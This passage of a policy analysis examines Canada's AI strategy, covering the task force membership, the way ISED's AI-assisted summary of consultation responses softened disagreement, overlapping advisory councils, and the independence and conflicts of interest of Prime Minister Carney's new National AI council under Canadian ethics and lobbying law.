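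| Spend $5.2 billion on internet access for First Nations | Natiea Vinson | Nothing comparable among the strategy's funded items |
| Avoid new agencies and structures for AI | David Naylor | Launched three more advisory councils |

A match between advice and a decision does not prove that the advice caused the decision. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that Solomon and Carney had been calling for sovereign computing and better access to capital before the consultation. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen wanted to use a digital safety commission for AI, but that commission had already appeared in a 2024 online harms bill. His more distinctive suggestion was to extend that law to AI platforms, and the government did so.

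Some ideas also lost their most demanding parts. Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed five projects, each with a single goal, such as drastically shortening waits for health care or reducing the share of Grade 3 pupils who fall behind. The government has funded one project so far. The strategy lists that project's aim as "improving health outcomes for Canadians", which almost any successful health project would meet. Agrawal is now on the council, so he can argue for a measurable goal before the government designs the next project.

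### Did the task force lean towards industry?

ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists the jobs of the 28 members. Twelve worked for companies or investment firms, and three more led organizations that support start-ups or represent technology businesses. Seven were academics, and one was a student. Sarah Ryan of CUPE was the only member from a union. Seven members worked on commercialization and helping companies grow, and four worked on safety and public trust. About half of the members came from business or its advocates, so the criticism is fair as a description of the membership.

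In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa thought expertise in governance and regulation was especially limited. She also writes that the government first appointed nobody from Canada's Black communities, despite the well-known risk of racial bias in AI, and added a Black law student after a group of Black scholars complained. Civil society groups boycotted the public consultation, which gave the public one month to respond, and set up their own "People's Consultation" with a deadline in March 2026.

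It is harder to tell whether a different membership would have produced a different strategy. Business members' advice varied. Joelle Pineau of Cohere warned that Canada had to address public hostility to AI or face a backlash, and some of the safety group's proposals ended up in legislation. But the strategy itself devoted its detail and money mainly to adoption, infrastructure and companies. A task force with more labour lawyers and fewer investors would probably have given ministers more detailed options for protecting people. The council has a similar weakness, and the labour and culture councils only partly make up for it, because they advise separately.

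### How a summary can hide a disagreement

ISED used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the public's responses and find common themes. The published summary also covered the task force's 32 reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared it with his own summaries of those reports, which he made with two other AI tools. He found that the government had softened the experts' advice. The experts wrote urgently about slow procurement and missed opportunities, and they disagreed about how much regulation Canada needed. The official version presented trust as a goal everyone agreed on and played down the downsides of pursuing it.

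Geist also relied on AI summaries, so his method was not much more rigorous than the government's, but his main finding, that the advice conflicted, holds up. A BetaKit reporter who read every page found the same, and Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser, concluded that the diagnosis was often consistent "but the prescriptions are not". ISED's website lists a call for "clear regulations and sector-specific standards" among the themes but leaves out the opposing view. The Logic reported that Debow had told Solomon to "avoid new regulations".

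Anyone could check the summary because ISED had published the full reports and the raw consultation data. Scassa, who is critical of much of the process, thinks publishing this material should become standard practice. The case also shows why a summary of the council's meetings, though better than nothing, would not be enough on a contested subject, since a sentence such as "members discussed the balance between innovation and safety" could describe anything from broad agreement to a serious split.

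### When two councils disagree

The council and the culture council could soon disagree about copyright. AI companies train their models on books, songs and articles, and many creators want them to ask permission and pay. The culture council includes people from Music Publishers Canada and a French-language book publishers' association. The council has to advise on how to help Canadian AI companies grow, and some of its members might argue that such payments would favour American rivals with more cash.

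As of early December 2026, the government had published no procedure for handling conflicting advice from its councils. If the culture council recommended compulsory payment and the National Council recommended an exemption for smaller Canadian developers, the ministers for ISED and Canadian Heritage would have to negotiate, because their departments share responsibility for copyright policy. Marc Miller, the culture minister, would probably defend the creators. Solomon's position would be more awkward, since he helped launch the culture council but is also responsible for the AI industry. If they could not agree, the question would go to Cabinet and, in practice, to Carney.

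By that point the National Council would have an advantage over the culture council, because its support team works in the PCO, which briefs the Prime Minister before Cabinet meets. The culture council's advice would probably reach Carney through Miller, as one part of a department's case. Carney could still side with the creators, but he would be more likely to have heard the National Council's argument in full.

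The councils don't have to agree. Publishers and AI investors have different interests, and a minister who receives two clear, conflicting recommendations knows more about the choice than one who receives a compromise. But officials might merge the recommendations into a single paragraph, as happened with the task force. The PCO could avoid this at almost no cost by giving Cabinet both recommendations as written, with a short note, approved by both councils, stating exactly where they differ.

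### Coordination or duplication

There is a good case for a central council, because only a group with a broad mandate can weigh competing concerns against each other. The labour council cannot easily judge what a limit on hiring software would cost small firms, and the culture council has no reason to think about hospitals. ISED's two bodies advise a department whose main job is to promote industry. The PCO is a sensible place for the central council because only the Prime Minister can settle a dispute between ministers.

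The case against having several councils is that each additional one takes up the time of a small group of experts and officials, and gives each minister another set of recommendations to choose from. Bengio could now give the government the same warning about AI safety through three bodies. The mandates also overlap. The council and the culture council are both meant to advise on implementing the strategy, and the council and the safety group both advise on making AI safer. Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, had recommended a temporary, high-level group to study other countries' strategies and produce one integrated plan for Canada. The council is high-level, but it has no published end date and no single plan to produce.

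ISED says the new council's work will "build on, rather than replace" that of the older council and the safety group, but does not explain who will do what. The statement also leaves out the labour council, which was still missing from ISED's overview of federal AI advisory bodies a month after that council first met. ISED publishes the strategy, so its failure to list every council advising on it suggests that coordination is still incomplete.

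So far, the government has added a council without publishing anything that would make it a coordinator. To change that, the PCO team could collect the other councils' advice before each meeting, and those councils' chairs could attend when a subject concerns them. The national council would then hear from the labour council and from employers before recommending anything on AI in hiring, for example.

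The government will soon have to decide what to do with ISED's two older bodies. Individual members serve two-year terms, so the terms of those appointed in early 2025 will probably need renewing by about March 2027. The PMO already describes the older council as concentrating on technical advice, but its terms of reference still cover most of the subjects on the new council's list. Ministers will have to rewrite them if they want the older council to have that narrower focus.

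## Independent advice and the Prime Minister's "active role"

In the statement that promised an "all of government" approach, the PMO also said Carney will "play an active role in setting the council's agenda", because "government action must match the speed of AI", according to The Canadian Press' *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). Three days earlier, the PMO had said the council's advice would be "independent". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is slightly more cautious, writing on its web page that the council "aims to provide" independent advice. BetaKit did not endorse the description, referring to "what it claims will be independent advice".

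Both descriptions can be true, but only if "independent" means less than many readers would assume.

### What Carney promised

The pledge concerns only the council's agenda. paNOW's headline shortened it to an "active role" in the council, which could suggest that Carney will sit on it. The PMO did not say that he would chair the council, attend its meetings, accept its advice or set its agenda alone. Members and PCO officials may be able to propose subjects, but as of early December 2026 the government had not published any rule on who decides if they and Carney disagree.

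The PMO promised "particular attention" to areas where departments' mandates overlap, such as AI in hiring. That wording doesn't exclude other areas, so Carney could still ask about a problem that belongs to a single department.

### The thirteen members

The October release gives the members' names but not their jobs. The table below relies mainly on *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (BetaKit, The Canadian Press, Dino and Hemmadi, 2026).

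| Member | Main role | Ties that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Economist at the University of Toronto; co-founded Creative Destruction Lab, which helps start-ups | Co-founded Intrepid Growth Partners, which has a US$525 million AI fund |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero | Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with $300 million |
| Sanja Fidler | Chief executive of Veeda AI; also teaches computer science at the University of Toronto | Her start-up develops models to control robots and other machines; she used to lead a lab at Nvidia |
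| John Graham | Head of CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money | The fund's many investments include data centres |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University | Part-time researcher at Google; advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 |
| Jordan Jacobs | Managing partner of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm | The firm invested early in Cohere and the self-driving company Waabi, and is raising a US$4 billion fund |
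| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at McKinsey | McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI |
| Valérie Pisano | Head of Mila, the Montréal AI institute | Mila has been negotiating new federal funding |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator | Carney's former principal secretary, a senior political aide |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser | Long career in the federal government |
| Louis Vachon | Former head of the National Bank of Canada | None in the launch coverage |
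| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare, an American internet company | Federal preference for Canadian-owned suppliers could cost Cloudflare business |
| Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada | Former Cohere director and former partner at Inovia, which invested in Cohere |

Seven members come mainly from business or investment, counting Agrawal and Fidler, who could also be classed as professors. Three come from research (Bengio, Hadfield and Pisano) and three from public office (Pichette, Pitfield and Thomas).

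### Who chooses the advisers and the questions

Advisers can be independent in at least four senses. The government may have had no say in choosing them, they may pick their own subjects, they may have nothing to gain from their advice, or they may be free to publish their views and disagree in public. The PMO has not said which it meant.

The council has little independence in its appointments. Carney announced the members and presumably chose them. The Prime Minister of Canada's October release does not mention an open competition, a fixed term or any protection from removal, so Carney can probably remove a member at any time. Pitfield is the most obvious example of a member with ties to Carney. He worked for Carney before he became a senator, and Carney must have recommended him for the Senate, because the Governor General appoints senators on the Prime Minister's advice. But senators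 can stay until the age of 75, so Pitfield no longer depends on Carney's goodwill in his main job.

Leaders normally choose their own advisers, and this is less of a concern than if they chose their own judges or auditors. Carney also chose Bengio, who is known internationally for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Carney probably would have left him out if he had wanted only encouragement.

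"Independent" and "active role" conflict most directly over the agenda. The simplest reading that reconciles them is that Carney will help choose the questions and the members will decide on the answers. Similarly, a client can ask a lawyer whether a contract is valid and get an unwelcome answer. But a good lawyer will also mention a problem the client didn't ask about, such as an unpaid tax bill. The council would need the same freedom to raise subjects Carney had not asked about, and nobody has said publicly whether it has that freedom.

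### What members could gain

The plan to guarantee 500 MW of computing power for Canadian AI companies shows how members' interests could affect their advice. Jacobs and Agrawal invest in the kind of company that might use the guarantee, and Fidler runs one. Graham's fund could finance the data centres. Zatlyn's company could lose business if the government favoured Canadian-owned suppliers. Even honest members could be swayed, because people easily come to believe that a policy that helps their industry also helps the country.

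If all five withdrew from the discussion, eight members would remain, but the council would lose most of the people who have built or financed AI companies. Vachon, a former banker, could still explain what lenders need. A more practical rule would require members to declare their interests before giving general advice and to leave the room when the council discusses a particular company. If the council discussed whether the government should buy a stake in Cohere, Jacobs should leave, and so should Pichette unless he has ended any financial interest in the company.

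Some members depend on the government instead. LawZero receives federal backing and Mila wants more, which could make Bengio and Pisano reluctant to criticize ministers, though there is no sign that it has. Hadfield's part-time work at Google would be relevant if the council discussed rules for large AI developers, but it also gives her some inside knowledge of how such a company works.

Carney's own business ties matter more if he helps to set the council's agenda. Before entering politics he chaired Brookfield Asset Management, part of a group that invests heavily in data centres and electricity. In 2025 he put his investments in a blind trust and agreed to an ethics screen, which keeps him out of decisions that specifically concern Brookfield. Such screens generally don't cover policies that affect a whole industry. He could therefore ask the council how to finance Canadian data centres,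 but he should not put a Brookfield project on its agenda.

### Which ethics rules apply

The legal position of most members depends on how Carney appointed them, which the government has not explained.

The Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest Act* (2017) sets two levels of duties. All "public office holders" must avoid conflicts of interest, withdraw from decisions that could benefit them, and not use inside information for private gain. "Reporting" public office holders must also give the Ethics Commissioner a confidential list of their assets and make some public declarations, and they generally may not run a business or hold an outside job. Part-time Cabinet appointees fall into this stricter category only if they receive an annual salary and benefits.

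| How someone became a member | Rules under the Act |
|---|---|
| Cabinet made the appointment; part-time, with no annual salary | Basic duties only |
| Cabinet made the appointment; part-time, with an annual salary and benefits | Basic duties, declarations and limits on outside work |
| The member holds a position in the PMO as an adviser, with or without pay | Basic duties, declarations and limits on outside work |
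| Carney simply invited the member | Probably none |

Unpaid advisers are not automatically exempt from the Act. According to the Government of Canada, a "ministerial adviser" can be part-time and unpaid but must hold a position in a minister's office. The council's support team is in the PCO, and there is no sign that the members have posts in the PMO. The Act also covers ministerial staff. In a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca, one speaker describes a member of a minister's staff as "somebody the minister hires to advise him". Council members advise Carney, but nobody has reported that he hired them.

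The government almost certainly did not intend the stricter rules to apply, because they would have required Jacobs to stop running Radical Ventures and Fidler to stop running Veeda AI. Most members therefore probably have either the basic duties under the Act or none.

Two members have clearer obligations because of their other jobs. Pichette, as the full-time head of a federal organization, is almost certainly in the stricter category, consistent with his blind trust and his discussions with the Ethics Commissioner. Pitfield must follow the Senate's ethics code and disclose his interests to the Senate Ethics Officer, who publishes a summary. The Lobbying Act also bars him, as a former senior political aide, from most paid federal lobbying for five years.

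Neither the October release nor the launch coverage mentions declarations of interests by the other eleven, who may have made them privately to the PCO. As of early December 2026, the government had not published any conflict-of-interest policy for the council.

The Lobbying Act defines public office holders differently from the Conflict of Interest Act, a witness told a parliamentary committee, according to another transcript on openparliament.ca. The Lobbying Act's definition covers senators and anyone whom Cabinet or a minister appoints to an "office or body", according to the Government of Canada. All thirteen members probably meet that definition, even if some are outside the Conflict of Interest Act. A lobbyist paid by a data-centre company to influence federal policy might therefore have to register before talking to Agrawal about it, even though Agrawal might not have to disclose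 what his fund owns.

Registered lobbyists must also file monthly reports of meetings they arrange with the most senior office holders. These include senators and the heads of departments, so the public record would include meetings with Pitfield, and probably Pichette, but not with most other members.

Members would not normally be lobbying when they give the council their own unpaid advice, because the Act applies to people who are paid to communicate with the government. But Jacobs earns his living from Radical Ventures, the firm he runs. If he told the council that Canada needed a larger fund for AI start-ups, a listener could not easily tell whether he was speaking as an expert or on behalf of the firm.

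### Freedom to disagree in public

The government has not published confidentiality rules for the council. Even if the same rules applied to every member, some would find it easier to speak out than others. Pichette runs a public organization under a minister and could hardly attack government policy in a newspaper. Pitfield can criticize government policy in the Senate, where parliamentary privilege protects him from lawsuits over what he says. Bengio has an international audience and, Hemmadi notes, often advises policymakers elsewhere.

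Any council member could resign in protest, as two members of the Net-Zero Advisory Body did in 2025. But resigning ends a member's access to the Prime Minister, so it is a poor way to express ordinary disagreement. It would be better to let members attach a short dissent to the council's advice. If most of the council wanted hospitals to adopt a system quickly and Bengio and Hadfield wanted more tests first, Carney could read both arguments. The public would benefit too, but only if the government published the advice.

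### The case against the membership

Critics of the membership say that business has too many seats, workers have none, and people who shaped the strategy are now advising on its revision. They conclude that the council will tend to recommend what suits AI companies.

The most detailed criticism of the council itself comes from AI by All, whose organizers sorted the members by sector. They found many people from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting, but nobody clearly representing labour, Indigenous peoples, disabled people or young people. They also want more expertise on the council in social policy, mental health and the environment. Their letter is fairly friendly and acknowledges the members' experience. The letter's web page showed no signatures in mid-October, so its level of support is unclear.

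Other critics raised concerns about business influence before the council existed, though their articles are not evidence about its thirteen members. In *Say Hi to Tech Bro Carney*, published in the online news magazine The Tyee, Holcroft (2025) attacked the earlier task force and its 30-day consultation, and accused the government of moving closer to Canada's own "tech bros". In June, The Tyee (2026) argued that Build Canada, the pro-growth policy group, has "a sympathetic ear" in Carney. It reported that the technology company Shopify had offered him a leadership role after he left the Bank of England, but he chose Brookfield. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy*, the National Union of Public and General Employees (2026) predicted that without stronger rules the only winners from AI would be private equity firms, many of them foreign.

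The claim about business is broadly right, since seven of the thirteen members come from business or investment. But they don't all want the same things from the government. Graham's fund invests on behalf of more than 20 million people, most of them current or former workers, and needs good returns more than it needs any one AI company to succeed. The launch coverage doesn't mention any personal AI investments by Lamarre or Vachon. Four of the thirteen members, Agrawal, Fidler, Jacobs and Zatlyn, have the most direct stake in technology companies.

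The National Council also has no members from unions. The government can reply that it listens to unions through their own council on AI and labour, where CUPE has already presented its demands. Unions can still object that they have less access to the Prime Minister, because Carney has promised to help set the National Council's agenda and the PMO has not announced a similar role for him on the labour council.

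Only Agrawal and Pichette served on both the council and the task force. According to BetaKit, Pichette had advised Canada to announce that it would become the world's cheapest provider of safe data-centre infrastructure. If the council reviewed a policy based on that idea, he might be slow to admit that it was failing, though he would also know better than most what it was supposed to achieve. Bengio, and presumably Pisano, also sat on ISED's older council, so about a third of the members have already advised Ottawa on AI. That is a reason to bring in some new people, but it doesn't prove that Ottawa takes advice only from the same small group.

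The critics' conclusion also depends on the assumption that members will recommend what benefits their own sector. Evidence from the task force is mixed, since its business members disagreed about regulation and some warned about public hostility to AI. Shared blind spots seem a greater danger than self-interest. Several members know what a start-up needs from an investor, but probably fewer know what happens to a warehouse worker when software sets the pace of work. The council could easily miss that problem even if no member were trying to protect a company.

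### The replies

Defenders of the council can say that expertise in AI sits mostly with the people who build, study and fund it. This is a good reason to include Fidler and Jacobs but a weaker one for leaving out everyone else, because much of the council's work concerns AI in use. A nurse who has used a system that predicts when patients will get worse knows things about it that its designer doesn't, such as how often staff ignore its warnings.

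A second reply is that the council has serious experts on safety and governance. Bengio chairs ISED's safety group, and Hadfield studies how law and regulation can keep AI systems in line with human values. She has proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers under public supervision. The two give the council more knowledge of AI risk than most governments have access to, but they cannot replace someone who knows how employers use AI at work, because preventing a future system from escaping human control is a different problem from stopping a payroll program from underpaying people.

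Who sits on the council can matter even though its advice is not binding. Members may help decide which problems Carney hears about and which solutions officials study first, while groups without a seat would usually find out later, if at all. If non-binding advice mattered little, there would be little reason to have the council.

On balance, the critics are right about who is missing but have not shown that the present members will give bad advice. Adding representatives of every affected group would make the council much larger and could turn its meetings into negotiations in which members defend their organizations' official positions. Carney could meet much of the criticism by adding two or three people as individual experts, such as a labour economist and a lawyer who represents people harmed by automated decisions. That would not satisfy AI by All's demand for a separate process with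 Indigenous governments, which concerns their constitutional rights as well as their expertise.

### What Carney's involvement could change

Carney's part in setting the agenda has advantages. If he asks about a problem himself, he is more likely to read the answer, and ministers are more likely to cooperate. The council's busy members may also take the work more seriously if they know he wants it. His attention is especially useful where departments disagree, since an adviser to one minister has little influence over another.

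Carney risks receiving good answers to a narrow set of questions. Suppose he asked how departments could buy AI systems faster, which involves at least Solomon, Lightbound and the Treasury Board. The council might recommend shorter contracts and a list of approved suppliers. But unless the question invited it or a member insisted, the council might not consider whether a shrinking public service would have enough people to check those systems' decisions. Carney could then truthfully say he had followed independent advice, even though it had not covered the hardest part of the problem.

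Members may also start to guess what he wants to hear. Advisers do this even when a leader sincerely asks for criticism, because they want to keep their access. Reserving part of each meeting for subjects the members choose would reduce the problem. So would publishing the agenda, which would let outsiders see what Carney asked about and what he left out.

In 1987 Prime Minister Brian Mulroney created the National Advisory Board on Science and Technology and chaired it himself, which is more than Carney has promised to do. The following year his government announced the Networks of Centres of Excellence, a programme that linked researchers across the country with industry. The board may deserve some of the credit for the programme.

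The board was less successful at changing how the government managed its own science. In 1990 one of its committees, led by the businessman Pierre Lortie, recommended an overhaul of federal research. Four years later, the Auditor General found that federal science and technology still lacked government-wide leadership and clear priorities. Having the Prime Minister as chair had not been enough to make departments work together, a problem Carney wants to give particular attention.

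Canada also had a more independent body at the time, the Science Council of Canada, which chose many of its own subjects and published its reports. Mulroney's government abolished it in the 1992 budget, along with many other agencies, largely to save money. The board he chaired survived until Jean Chrétien's government replaced it in 1996. Closeness to the Prime Minister may have helped the board last, but it did not ensure that departments followed its advice.

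Setting the agenda is the easier part of the job. To do better than Mulroney's board on problems that cross departments, Carney would also have to assign each recommendation he accepts to a particular minister and ask for a report by a fixed date.
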